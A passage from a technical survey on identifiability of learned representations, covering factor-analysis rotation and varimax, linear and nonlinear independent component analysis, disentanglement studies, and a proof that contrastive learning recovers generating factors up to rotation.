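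*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) added a second loss to encourage compression. It trains a small network to predict the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. If both losses reach their optimum, the state is sufficient for the whole future, because we can decode the next token's probabilities from it, update it with that token and repeat. But the state needn't be minimal, since one that stored the entire past would also meet both conditions. The past and the next token determine the next state. Any compression must therefore come from the small network's limited capacity. In their experiments, Teoh and colleagues obtained more compact representations than next-token training alone produced.

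## Can statistics choose among rotated versions of the same factors?

The theorems about softmax models and optimal predictors allow many equivalent representations and give no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Psychologists met a similar problem in the 1930s when they tried to infer mental abilities from test scores using factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few unobserved causes.

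### The problem of rotation

Suppose that many people take the same tests. For each person, the factor model is

x = Λf + ε.

The vector x holds the test scores, measured from their averages, and f holds the person's factors, such as verbal ability. The matrix Λ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The vector ε holds the part of each score that has nothing to do with the other tests, such as luck on the day. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the scores is

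ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the variances of ε. Now replace Λ with ΛQ and f with Qᵀf, for any orthogonal matrix Q. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and the covariance is the same because ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ.

For example, take four tests that each have a loading of 0.8 on one of two factors, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees.

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
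|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both versions give a correlation of 0.64 between the two verbal tests, 0.64 between the two number tests, and zero between a verbal test and a number test. They fit any data equally well, but the original version has separate verbal and numerical abilities, while the rotated version has a general ability that helps on all four tests and a second factor for being better with numbers than with words.

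Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, showed that the freedom is larger if the factors may be correlated, since a change in the loadings can then cancel any invertible matrix applied to the factors. Requiring uncorrelated factors with variance 1 reduces this freedom to the orthogonal matrices, and they called what remains the problem of rotation. If the factors and ε are Gaussian, the covariance fixes the whole distribution of the scores, so more data can't help choose among the rotations.

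Two tests per factor are too few to determine even the sizes of the loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.71 on the verbal factor would also give a correlation of 0.64. Anderson and Rubin proved that the loadings are determined except for rotation if the tests left after removing any one of them still include two separate groups that each determine all the factors. Adding a third test for each ability would meet this condition.

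### General intelligence or several abilities?

In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that all mental tests share a single factor, general intelligence or *g*. If only one factor connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so four tests must satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄. The four tests above don't satisfy this equation, because the left side is 0.41 and the right side is zero.

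The American psychologist Louis Thurstone thought that Spearman's check tested for the wrong thing. In *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934), an address to the American Psychological Association, he argued that real sets of tests rarely pass it unless someone has chosen them to pass. Several sets can also pass separately, each with its own factor, but fail when combined, and it is then unclear which factor is *g*. Thurstone reanalysed twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman and found that two factors were enough, with the verbal tests in one cluster and the perceptual tests in another. Brown had identified the perceptual cluster with *g* and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that one could just as well call the verbal cluster *g* and attribute the rest to a special perceptual ability.

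He considered the position of the axes arbitrary, but pointed out that rotation doesn't affect the relations between clusters. In the four-test example, the verbal and numerical clusters are at a right angle in both versions. In a set of nine real tests, the angle between the verbal and performance clusters was smaller, because all the tests were positively correlated. These angles describe the data without a choice of axes. Thurstone still hoped that psychologists would eventually find axes that matched independent genetic causes.

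### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone then proposed choosing the rotation of the axes that leaves as many loadings as possible at zero, a rule he called simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints the five criteria he gave in 1947. Among other things, each test should have at least one zero loading, and few tests should load on both factors of any pair. When these criteria hold, a plot of one factor against another shows "radial streaks", lines of points running outwards from the origin. Thurstone turned the axes by hand until they lay along the streaks.

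In 1958 Henry Kaiser replaced this judgement with a formula. Write λ_jℓ for the loading of test j on factor ℓ after rotation, and p for the number of tests. Varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

V = Σ_ℓ [ (1/p) Σ_j λ_jℓ⁴ − ((1/p) Σ_j λ_jℓ²)² ].

Each bracket is the variance of one column's squared loadings, which is large when some loadings are large and the rest are near zero. In the unrotated example, each column has squared loadings of 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, whose variance is 0.102, so V = 0.205. In the rotated version, every squared loading is 0.32, so V = 0. At an angle θ from the original axes, V = 0.205 cos²(2θ). V is largest only at multiples of 90 degrees, and these rotations do no more than swap the factors or flip their signs.

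Statisticians have long objected that this is a convention. Varimax can't improve the fit, so on this view using it reflects a preference for tidy tables and reveals nothing about the mind. Rohe and Zeng found that textbooks repeat the objection and then recommend rotation anyway, because it tends to make factors easier to interpret. The objection has force because Varimax returns an answer even when the data have no preferred axes. Thurstone himself gave the example of points spread evenly inside a circle, where no placement of the axes would be convincing.

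### Why heavy tails reveal the axes

Rohe and Zeng reply that the objection applies fully only to Gaussian factors. The joint density of two independent Gaussian factors with variance 1 is proportional to

exp(−a²/2) · exp(−b²/2) = exp(−(a² + b²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Every rotation leaves it unchanged, so there is nothing for any method to detect.

James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent coordinates that rotation leaves unchanged. If rotation leaves the density unchanged, the density must be a function of a² + b². Because a and b are independent, the density is also a function of a times a function of b, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. A function of a² plus a function of b² can equal a function of a² + b² only if all three are linear, so the log density is linear in a² + b² and the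 distribution is Gaussian.

Suppose two independent factors are each zero for 90% of people and equal to √10 or −√10, with equal probability, for the rest. Each has variance 1. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with mean zero and variance 1, is 10 for each of these factors and 3 for a Gaussian.

| | Correlation | Kurtosis of each coordinate | Average of a²b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, true axes | 0 | 10 | 1 |
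| Sparse factors, rotated 45° | 0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian factors, any rotation | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The two sets of axes have the same correlations but differ in the other columns. Rotation mixes the independent factors, which makes the coordinates closer to Gaussian. The rotated coordinates are also dependent, though uncorrelated. If only one true factor is active, both rotated coordinates are non-zero and equally large.

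The effect of any angle is easy to calculate. If the factors' kurtosis exceeds 3 by κ₁ and κ₂, the kurtosis values of the rotated coordinates add up to

6 + (κ₁ + κ₂)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The last bracket is 1 at multiples of 90 degrees and smaller everywhere else. Varimax maximises this sum when applied to people's factor values, which all have the same variance. It therefore finds the true axes if κ₁ and κ₂ are positive, but it can't choose a rotation if both are zero, because the sum is then the same at every angle.

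Rohe and Zeng proved the general version for any number of factors. If the factors are independent and leptokurtic (with kurtosis above 3), only the correct rotation and its signed permutations maximise the expected varimax score. They also proved that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. Its rare nonzero values must be large to produce a given variance, and large values raise the average fourth power most. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was checking the condition that varimax needs.

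Rohe and Zeng's main example is a table recording which of 102,660 words occur in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of its principal components show streaks at various angles, and varimax rotates them to line up with the axes. They still had to judge which components to keep. They computed fifty, removed twelve that a few articles dominated, and kept the first eight. The method also becomes less reliable as the distributions approach the Gaussian. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) works out when it fails for weakly leptokurtic or numerous factors.

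This reply justifies varimax as a statistical method but doesn't settle the argument about intelligence, because mental abilities are positively correlated rather than independent, and ability scores are often close to bell-shaped.

### Independent component analysis

Signal-processing researchers arrived at the same idea while working on problems such as separating voices recorded together by several microphones. The model is x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the entries of s are independent. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presented the method as an extension of principal component analysis (PCA), which removes correlations but no other dependence. He proved that if at most one factor is Gaussian, the data determine A and s up to the order and scale of the factors. The scale is undetermined because doubling a factor and halving its column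 in A leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both.

The proof starts with whitening, a linear step that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. If s and s′ are two sets of independent factors that explain the same data, both scaled to variance 1, then s′ = Qs for some orthogonal Q. In the early 1950s Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Unless Q is a signed permutation, at least two of its columns have more than one non-zero entry, so at least two factors each appear in several coordinates of s′. Those factors would all have to be Gaussian, but the theorem being proved allows at most one Gaussian factor. A single one causes no ambiguity because there is no second Gaussian factor to mix it with.

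The theorem requires linear mixing, no noise, and at least as many measurements as factors. With nonlinear mixing, independence alone is not enough to identify the factors. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives the exact condition for identifiability when there are more factors than measurements.

### Choosing axes in a network

Independent component analysis (ICA) can be applied to a network's activations in the same way, with texts or images in place of people. It is particularly useful for representations that are unique up to an invertible matrix. Suppose two models have representations f and f′, with f′(x) = Af(x) for an invertible matrix A. Whitening both representations reduces A to an orthogonal matrix. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. The same coordinates are available in both models,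 so if the best rotation is unique, ICA finds the same axes in both, up to order and sign. A 2026 theorem extends this result to models that agree only approximately.

This agreement between models doesn't require independent factors. Independence is needed only to conclude that the axes also match the factors behind the data, so it is a condition for structural identifiability but not statistical identifiability.

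Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional word vectors. Many axes had a recognisable theme. For example, "ferrari" scored highly on one axis for cars and another for Italian words. To measure how consistent the themes were, they took the top five words on each axis, added an unrelated word and scored how much it stood out, based on its distance from the others. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and PCA 1.13.

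They also ran ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages and used translations to match the axes. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, plants and meals appeared in all seven. Axes also matched between word vectors and the language model BERT, and between several image models. PCA axes matched less well.

Another of their experiments directly tests the argument about invertible matrices. They translated English words into five other languages before and after distorting each language's vectors with a random rotation and rescaling. ICA found the right word 19.5% of the time before the distortion and 18.6% after. The accuracy of an orthogonal map fitted to known translations fell from 85.0% to 18.7%. ICA is therefore robust to the distortion, as the theory predicts, but its low accuracy on the original vectors counts against Yamagiwa and colleagues' description of the axes as nearly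 universal.

The axes also vary from run to run because the usual algorithm, FastICA, starts from a random rotation. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran it ten times on embeddings from each of three languages and grouped similar components. Of 300 groups, only 118 were highly consistent in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. Across the languages, they found 47 groups of matching components, 26 of which included all three.

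One possible reason is that the components aren't independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the average of a²b², where a and b are a word's scores on two components. This average is 1 under independence. It was 2.32 for a component about DNA and one about acids, and 1.93 for dishes and beer, but 0.99 for dishes and a component about statesmen and philosophers. The excess comes from words that score highly on both components, such as "ribose" for DNA and acids. Components with related meanings therefore systematically violate the independence assumption of Comon's theorem, so the theorem can't be used to show that these axes are the true factors of language.

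Until recently, researchers had rarely used ICA on the inner layers of language models, partly because FastICA often fails there. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. At first, FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. They raised this to 10 by scaling every activation to length 1 and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged. For layers that still failed, they reduced the number of components.

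After scaling, the method is no longer guaranteed to find the same axes in two equivalent models. An invertible matrix can change the relative lengths of activations, so the models' scaled activations may not be linearly related. Rotations preserve length, so the method still gives the same axes if the models can differ only by a rotation of the residual stream.

Liu and Han then examined 150 randomly chosen components. An annotator gave 127 of them a confident label, such as "after" or "gaming language". A second annotator tested these labels on new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The audit had no comparison group of random directions, so the share of labelled components is hard to judge. In a separate test that did include comparisons, they trained simple classifiers on a handful of components to recognise concepts such as the topic of a news article. ICA consistently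 did better than PCA, and about as well as sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe each activation with a few directions from a large dictionary.

The two successful methods often find different axes, however. For the typical component in the audit, the most similar direction in the autoencoder's dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.43. A perfect match was impossible because ICA can return at most as many components as the layer has dimensions, and these dictionaries are much larger. Still, an axis can be useful and easy to label even when other choices are also reasonable.

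## When can hidden factors be recovered after nonlinear mixing?

Comon's theorem assumes that each observation is a weighted sum of the hidden factors. Few real observations have this form. When an object moves across a photograph, for example, no pixel's brightness is proportional to the object's position. Nonlinear independent component analysis therefore replaces the mixing matrix A with an unknown smooth, invertible function f:

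x = f(s).

The factors in s are still independent, and the aim is to recover them from x alone. Recovering them would be structural identifiability, because the recovered factors would be the ones that generated the data.

### Why independence is not enough

*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if f is unrestricted. The false solutions differ from the true factors by more than order and scale. We can build a false solution in three steps. Suppose there are two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1.

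1. Turn each factor into a Gaussian by moving every value to the same percentile of a bell curve.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees.
3. Turn each coordinate back into an evenly spread variable by reversing step 1.

| Original factors | After step 1 | After step 2 | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

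The two rows differ only in the second original factor, but both new factors change. The new factors are still independent and evenly spread, like the originals. Steps 1 and 3 change each coordinate separately, so they can't create dependence, and the rotation in step 2 keeps the independent Gaussians independent. If m is the three steps combined, the factors m(s) with the mixing function f∘m⁻¹ produce the same data as s with f.

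In linear factor analysis, only Gaussian factors can be rotated without changing the distribution of the data. With nonlinear mixing, the same ambiguity affects all continuous factors, because a nonlinear function can turn any of them into a Gaussian.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) reviews another construction, which Georges Darmois published in 1952. For example, the first factor could be a person's height, and the second their weight percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are evenly spread at every height, so they are independent of height. The construction also works if we start from a function of height and weight, so independence gives no reason to prefer one starting variable to another.

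### A test with 12,000 models

Many researchers hoped that neural networks would find the true factors anyway. They call a representation disentangled if a change in one factor changes only one coordinate. They usually used a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an image into a few latent variables and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards independent Gaussians, which brings back the original rotation problem.

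In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) generalised the three steps to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. They constructed infinitely many remixings that preserve the distribution and make every new factor depend on every old one. They then trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE variants designed for disentanglement, six penalty strengths per variant, seven image data sets and 50 random starts. Because the factors behind the images were known, they could score the results with six published measures.

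The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. Some runs disentangled the factors well, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify those runs without knowing the factors. Reconstruction error, for example, was not a useful guide. They also tried choosing the settings that had scored best on a different data set. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusion.

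All the models shared one architecture, and the images were simple, so the experiments don't rule out success with other designs. The theorem doesn't rule it out either, because it allows any mixing function, and real mixing functions may have structure that a method can use. But a method that succeeds must rely on some assumption that fits the data. Researchers have proved identifiability under three main kinds of assumption.

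### Conditions that change the factors

Suppose we collect data under several conditions that change the factors' distributions but not the mixing function. In the first condition, two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1, so they remain independent after a 45-degree rotation, and a test of independence can't rule the rotation out. In the second, their variances are 4 and 1. The same rotation gives coordinates with a covariance of 1.5 or −1.5, depending on the direction of rotation, so they are no longer independent. An incorrect solution escapes detection only if its factors are independent in every condition, which becomes harder as conditions are added.

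Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this into a practical method. They cut a time series into segments and train a network to tell which segment each data point came from. In segment τ, they assume that factor i has log density λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) plus a constant. If only the variance of a Gaussian changes, for example, q(s) = −s²/2 and λ is one over the variance. The log density of an observation is then

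log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) + log|det J(x)| − log Z(τ),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹ and Z is a normalising constant. The J term is unknown but the same in every segment. Subtracting the first segment's log density removes it, much as the softmax denominator cancelled in the likelihood-ratio proof:

log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + constant.

An optimal classifier's log-odds between two segments of equal length are equal to the left side. The classifier computes them as a linear function of its last hidden layer h(x). Writing one equation per segment gives

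L q(s) = W h(x) + β,

where L contains the differences in λ, W the classifier's weights and β constants. If L has rank n, where n is the number of factors, then q(s) = Ah(x) + d for some invertible matrix A and constant vector d. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) can then remove A.

In the two-factor example, suppose a third segment has variances 1 and 4. Comparing the second segment with the first gives 0.375s₁² plus a constant, and comparing the third with the first gives 0.375s₂² plus a constant, so the two squares are now separate. If both variances always changed together, every comparison would give a multiple of s₁² + s₂², and no amount of data from such segments would separate them.

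The method recovers q(sᵢ), so in this case it loses the sign of each factor. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that the signs can be recovered in principle, because f is invertible, but they expect this to be very difficult to implement. In simulations with 20 factors, their method recovered q(sᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the alternatives they tried failed. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell as they added layers to the mixing network.

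They also trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. A simple classifier then used the learned features to predict whether volunteers in other sessions were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. The classifier did better with these features than with features from the other methods. This shows that the features are useful, but it can't show that they match the true factors behind the recordings, because nobody knows what those factors are.

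### From time to any extra variable

The same argument applies to conditions other than periods of time. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) replaces the segment with any observed variable u, such as a class label, the previous data point or the sound that accompanies an image. The factors must be independent of one another given u. A network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u shuffled, and its score must be a sum of terms that each use one feature hᵢ(x) and u.

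The theorem also requires a variability condition. At a given point and value of u, the first and second derivatives of the n factors' log densities form a list of 2n numbers. For every point, there must be 2n + 1 values of u such that subtracting the first value's list from each of the others gives 2n linearly independent lists.

The number comes from the proof, which treats the true factors as functions of the learned features and considers any two features at a time. If a factor depended on both, certain combinations of its derivatives would be non-zero. There are two such combinations for each factor, or 2n in total, and the differences between conditions give 2n linear equations for them. When the equations are independent, every combination must be zero. Each factor then depends on only one feature, so the features match the factors up to order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear,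 rescaling of each one.

The condition fails if only the variances of Gaussian factors change. Each factor's slope and curvature then change in a fixed proportion, so the lists span at most n dimensions instead of 2n. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved a separate theorem for this case, but it leaves an invertible matrix undetermined, as in time-contrastive learning.

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues used the same idea to build an identifiable VAE, in which the assumed distribution of the latent variables depends on u. Each factor's distribution has k adjustable parameters, such as a mean and a variance, and the changes in these parameters across nk + 1 values of u must form an invertible matrix. Unlike the earlier theorems, theirs allows noise and more observed variables than factors.

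| Result | What changes between conditions | Conditions needed | With ten factors | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive learning, then linear ICA | One parameter per factor, such as its variance | n + 1 | 11 | Order, and any detail that q discards |
| Auxiliary-variable theorem | Slope and curvature of each log density | 2n + 1 | 21 | Order, and an invertible rescaling of each factor |
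| Identifiable VAE | k parameters per factor | nk + 1 | 21 if k = 2 | Usually order, and a separate function of each factor |

The "usually" in the last row has an important exception. If the factors are Gaussian with fixed variances and only their means shift between conditions, we can rotate the factors and their means together without changing the data, so the shifts don't determine the axes.

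Khemakhem and colleagues tested their identifiable VAE on simulated data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points each. After matching each learned variable to a true factor, they measured an average correlation above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two of the disentanglement variants from the 12,000-model study failed to recover the factors. When one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, the classifier used in time-contrastive learning became accurate without separating the factors, but the identifiable VAE, which has to model all the data, still separated them.

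Khemakhem and colleagues also published a theorem for discrete observations, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their remaining theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to text, which is discrete.

Researchers can check some of these theorems' assumptions. They can test whether the recovered factors are independent within each condition, and use the fitted parameters to check the variability condition. Dependence between the recovered factors would be evidence against either the model or its training. It is harder to rule out that a condition changes the mixing as well as the factors, as when two hospitals use different scanners. Class labels can also make factors dependent. Among photographs labelled "bird", a blue background probably goes with spread wings.

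### Restricting the mixing function

Other theorems restrict the mixing function f instead of requiring conditions or labels. The simplest restriction is that f preserves distances, as rolling up a sheet of paper preserves distances measured along the sheet. If two such functions explain the same data, their factors can differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. Linear ICA then finds the axes if at most one factor is Gaussian. This restriction is useful only when there are more observed variables than factors. When the numbers are equal, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* proves that f must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift.

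Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studied several larger classes of function.

| Mixing functions | Example | Do the data determine the factors? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal: preserve angles | A map projection that keeps the shapes of small areas | Yes, up to a signed permutation, a shift and a common scale |
| Orthogonal columns: a small change in one factor moves x at a right angle to a small change in another | Polar coordinates | Locally; the global question is open |
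| Volume-preserving | Stirring a liquid | No, not even locally |

"Locally" means, roughly, that we can't gradually deform the true solution into a false one without changing the data or leaving the class. A false solution could still exist far from the true one. Preserving volume isn't enough, because a volume-preserving map can mix the factors without changing their distribution. For example, if two factors are spread evenly over a square, we can rotate the points inside a disc by an angle that falls smoothly to zero at the disc's edge. The points remain evenly spread, so the new coordinates are still independent, but inside the disc each one depends on both factors.

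The result for orthogonal columns may help explain the successful runs in the 12,000-model study. Buchholz and colleagues cite several papers showing that VAE training pushes the columns of the decoder's derivative matrix towards being at right angles to each other. A VAE would then suit data whose true mixing function has this property, although false solutions could still exist because the global question is open.

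Piecewise-linear functions are another important class because every ReLU network computes one. In 2022, Bohdan Kivva and colleagues proved that if the mixing function is piecewise linear and the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians, the factors are identifiable, in general up to an invertible matrix and a shift. The three-step construction doesn't apply here because steps 1 and 3 use curved functions. The proof assumes that the mixing is piecewise linear, which a programmer can guarantee for a decoder but not for a camera.

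Nelson and colleagues relaxed exact distance preservation to a bound on how much f stretches or shrinks small distances. Their theorem guarantees recovery of the factors up to a signed permutation and a bounded error. It suggests a simple method: train an ordinary autoencoder and apply linear ICA to its latent variables. On artificial benchmarks, this was competitive with some of the best disentanglement methods. Francesco Locatello, who led the 2018 study, also worked on this result, which doesn't contradict his impossibility theorem because it restricts the mixing function.

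Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large model of cell microscopy images. This separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, and predictions on new kinds of data improved substantially. The separation matters to biologists even if the theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly.

The assumptions are hard to check. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is difficult to test even for a trained decoder, although several common training techniques push networks towards satisfying it. Testing the real process would require access to the hidden factors. It's also easy to think of violations. For example, recolouring a large object changes more pixels than recolouring a small one, so the same step in colour covers a larger distance in some images than in others.

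### Sparse dependence

Thurstone's simple structure criterion, which favors as many zero loadings as possible, has a nonlinear counterpart. Suppose two factors produce four measurements and each factor affects only two of them, so the true model has four links between factors and measurements. If we replace the factors with two variables that each mix both, every measurement generally depends on both new variables, which makes eight links. Choosing the model with the fewest links therefore recovers the true factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each.

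One sufficient condition is that, for every factor, there is a group of measurements that share that factor and no other. Photographs often violate this condition. If the lighting affects every pixel, any group of pixels that depends on an object's colour also depends on the lighting. The condition is more plausible for data such as questionnaires, where someone can write questions about a single topic.

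Links can also be sparse over time. Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues showed in 2022 that factors can be recoverable when each depends on only a few factors from the previous step, or when each action affects only a few factors. In a robot arm, for example, a motor command might directly change the angle of just one joint. Their method learns the factors and links together and penalises the number of links. If the pattern of links meets a further criterion, only the order of the factors and the scale of each remain unknown. They confirmed this on simulated data built to have the required sparsity.

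With real data, a fitted model can have few links even if the true process isn't sparse. A related assumption, which David Klindt and colleagues made in 2020, is easier to check: factors usually change little between video frames but occasionally jump. They measured the positions and sizes of objects in natural videos and found this pattern. Their model, a VAE designed for such changes, disentangled the factors reliably on several standard benchmarks.

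### How much data is enough?

All these theorems assume unlimited data, and Reizinger and colleagues describe finite-sample analysis as almost entirely missing from the field. A few results exist for the approach that uses an extra variable u. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) starts from the linear equations in the auxiliary-variable proof. With a finite sample, their right-hand sides are only close to zero, so the learned features may still mix the factors slightly. The amount of mixing depends on how close the equations are to being linearly dependent, as measured by the smallest singular value of their matrix.

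In the two-factor example, when the first variance rises from 1 to 4, the log-odds between segments contain the term 0.375s₁², so an error of 0.01 in the log-odds becomes an error of about 0.03 in s₁². If the variance rises only from 1 to 1.02, the coefficient is 0.0098, and the same error in the log-odds becomes an error of about 1. Both cases satisfy the theorem's rank condition, provided another segment separates the second factor. But if errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, the second case requires about 1,500 times as much data for the same accuracy.

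*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) quantifies this dependence with a number Δ, which measures how diversely u changes the factors. If Δ is zero, the factors are not identifiable. If Δ is positive, one theorem bounds how far a trained model's loss is from the optimum, and a second converts that gap into an error in the recovered factors. Together they give a sufficient sample size. The guarantee also assumes that the network can represent the solution and that the optimisation problem is well behaved. Since Δ depends on the hidden factors, a researcher can't calculate it before recovering them.

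## Does contrastive learning recover the factors that generated the data?

Time-contrastive learning recovers hidden factors by training a network to predict which period each data point came from. Contrastive learning for images trains a network to identify which images belong together. SimCLR, the standard example, was developed through experiments without drawing on identifiability theory, as Reizinger and colleagues note in *Position*. Researchers later found that a similar identifiability theorem applies to its loss.

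### The InfoNCE loss

A positive pair consists of two related images, x and x⁺. These are usually altered copies of one photograph, and the alterations, called augmentations, include cropping, blurring and changing the colours. The negatives x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻ are random images from the data set. An encoder f turns each image into a vector of fixed length, and training minimises the average of

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ].

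This loss, called InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy for picking the true partner of x out of M + 1 candidates. The temperature τ controls how much the dot products matter. For example, suppose τ = 0.5 and the dot products are 0.9 with the partner and 0 and −0.5 with two negatives. The model then gives the partner a probability of 0.82, so the loss is 0.20.

InfoNCE has the softmax form, so the likelihood-ratio proof covers agreement between two encoders, but not whether either has found the true factors. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, added the missing assumptions:

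- The factors of each image form a vector z of length 1 in N dimensions, and these vectors cover the unit sphere evenly.
- Given z, the partner's factors z̃ have a density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on a sphere. A larger κ brings partners closer together, and the spread is the same in every direction.
- A smooth mixing function g turns factors into images and never produces the same image from different factors.
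- The encoder is smooth, flexible enough to undo g, and produces vectors in N dimensions that all have length √(τκ). The network can reach this length by learning to rescale its output.
- There are unlimited negatives, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

Under these assumptions, the encoder recovers z up to an orthogonal transformation and a constant scale.

### The proof in three steps

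Let h = f∘g be the map from the true factors to the learned vector. As M grows, the sum over negatives approaches M times an average over all images. Apart from the constant log M, the loss becomes

−E[h(z)·h(z̃)]/τ + E_z[ log E_z′[ exp(h(z)·h(z′)/τ) ] ],

where z and z̃ are partners and z′ is random. The first term is low when partners have similar vectors, and the second is low when the vectors spread out. Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola derived this formula in 2020. Zimmermann and colleagues noticed that, because z′ covers the sphere evenly, the inner average is proportional to the constant C(z) that normalises the distribution

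q(z̃|z) = exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / C(z).

Up to a constant, the loss is therefore the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners, p(z̃|z), and the model's distribution q.

The second step uses the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when q = p, which the map h(z) = √(τκ) z achieves. Every optimal h must then satisfy

exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / C(z) = exp(κ z·z̃) / C_p,

where C_p normalises p. If we set z̃ = z, both exponents equal κ, so the two constants are equal. Taking logarithms gives

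h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ for all z and z̃.

So h preserves dot products, up to a constant factor.

For the third step, let e₁, …, e_N be the unit vectors along the axes. Because h multiplies every dot product by τκ, the vectors h(eᵢ) all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The dot product of h(z) with h(eᵢ) is τκzᵢ, so h(z) has the same coordinates along these new axes as z has along the old ones, apart from scale. So h is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, times a constant. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this step by differentiating, which is why they assumed smoothness. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) proved the theorem without that assumption in *The Loss Is Not Enough*.

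With N = 2, the sphere is a circle and the only factor is an angle. Suppose the images show one object in every hue of the colour wheel, and partners typically differ by 20°. An encoder could distort the wheel by mapping the angle θ to θ + 0.5 sin θ (in radians). Partners would then be about 30° apart near θ = 0° and 10° apart near θ = 180°. The true spread is 20° everywhere, so the model's predictions would be wrong in both places. Only rotating or reflecting the whole wheel preserves the spread. Single images couldn't rule out the distortion, but pairs can, because how often two images occur as partners indicates how far apart their hues are.

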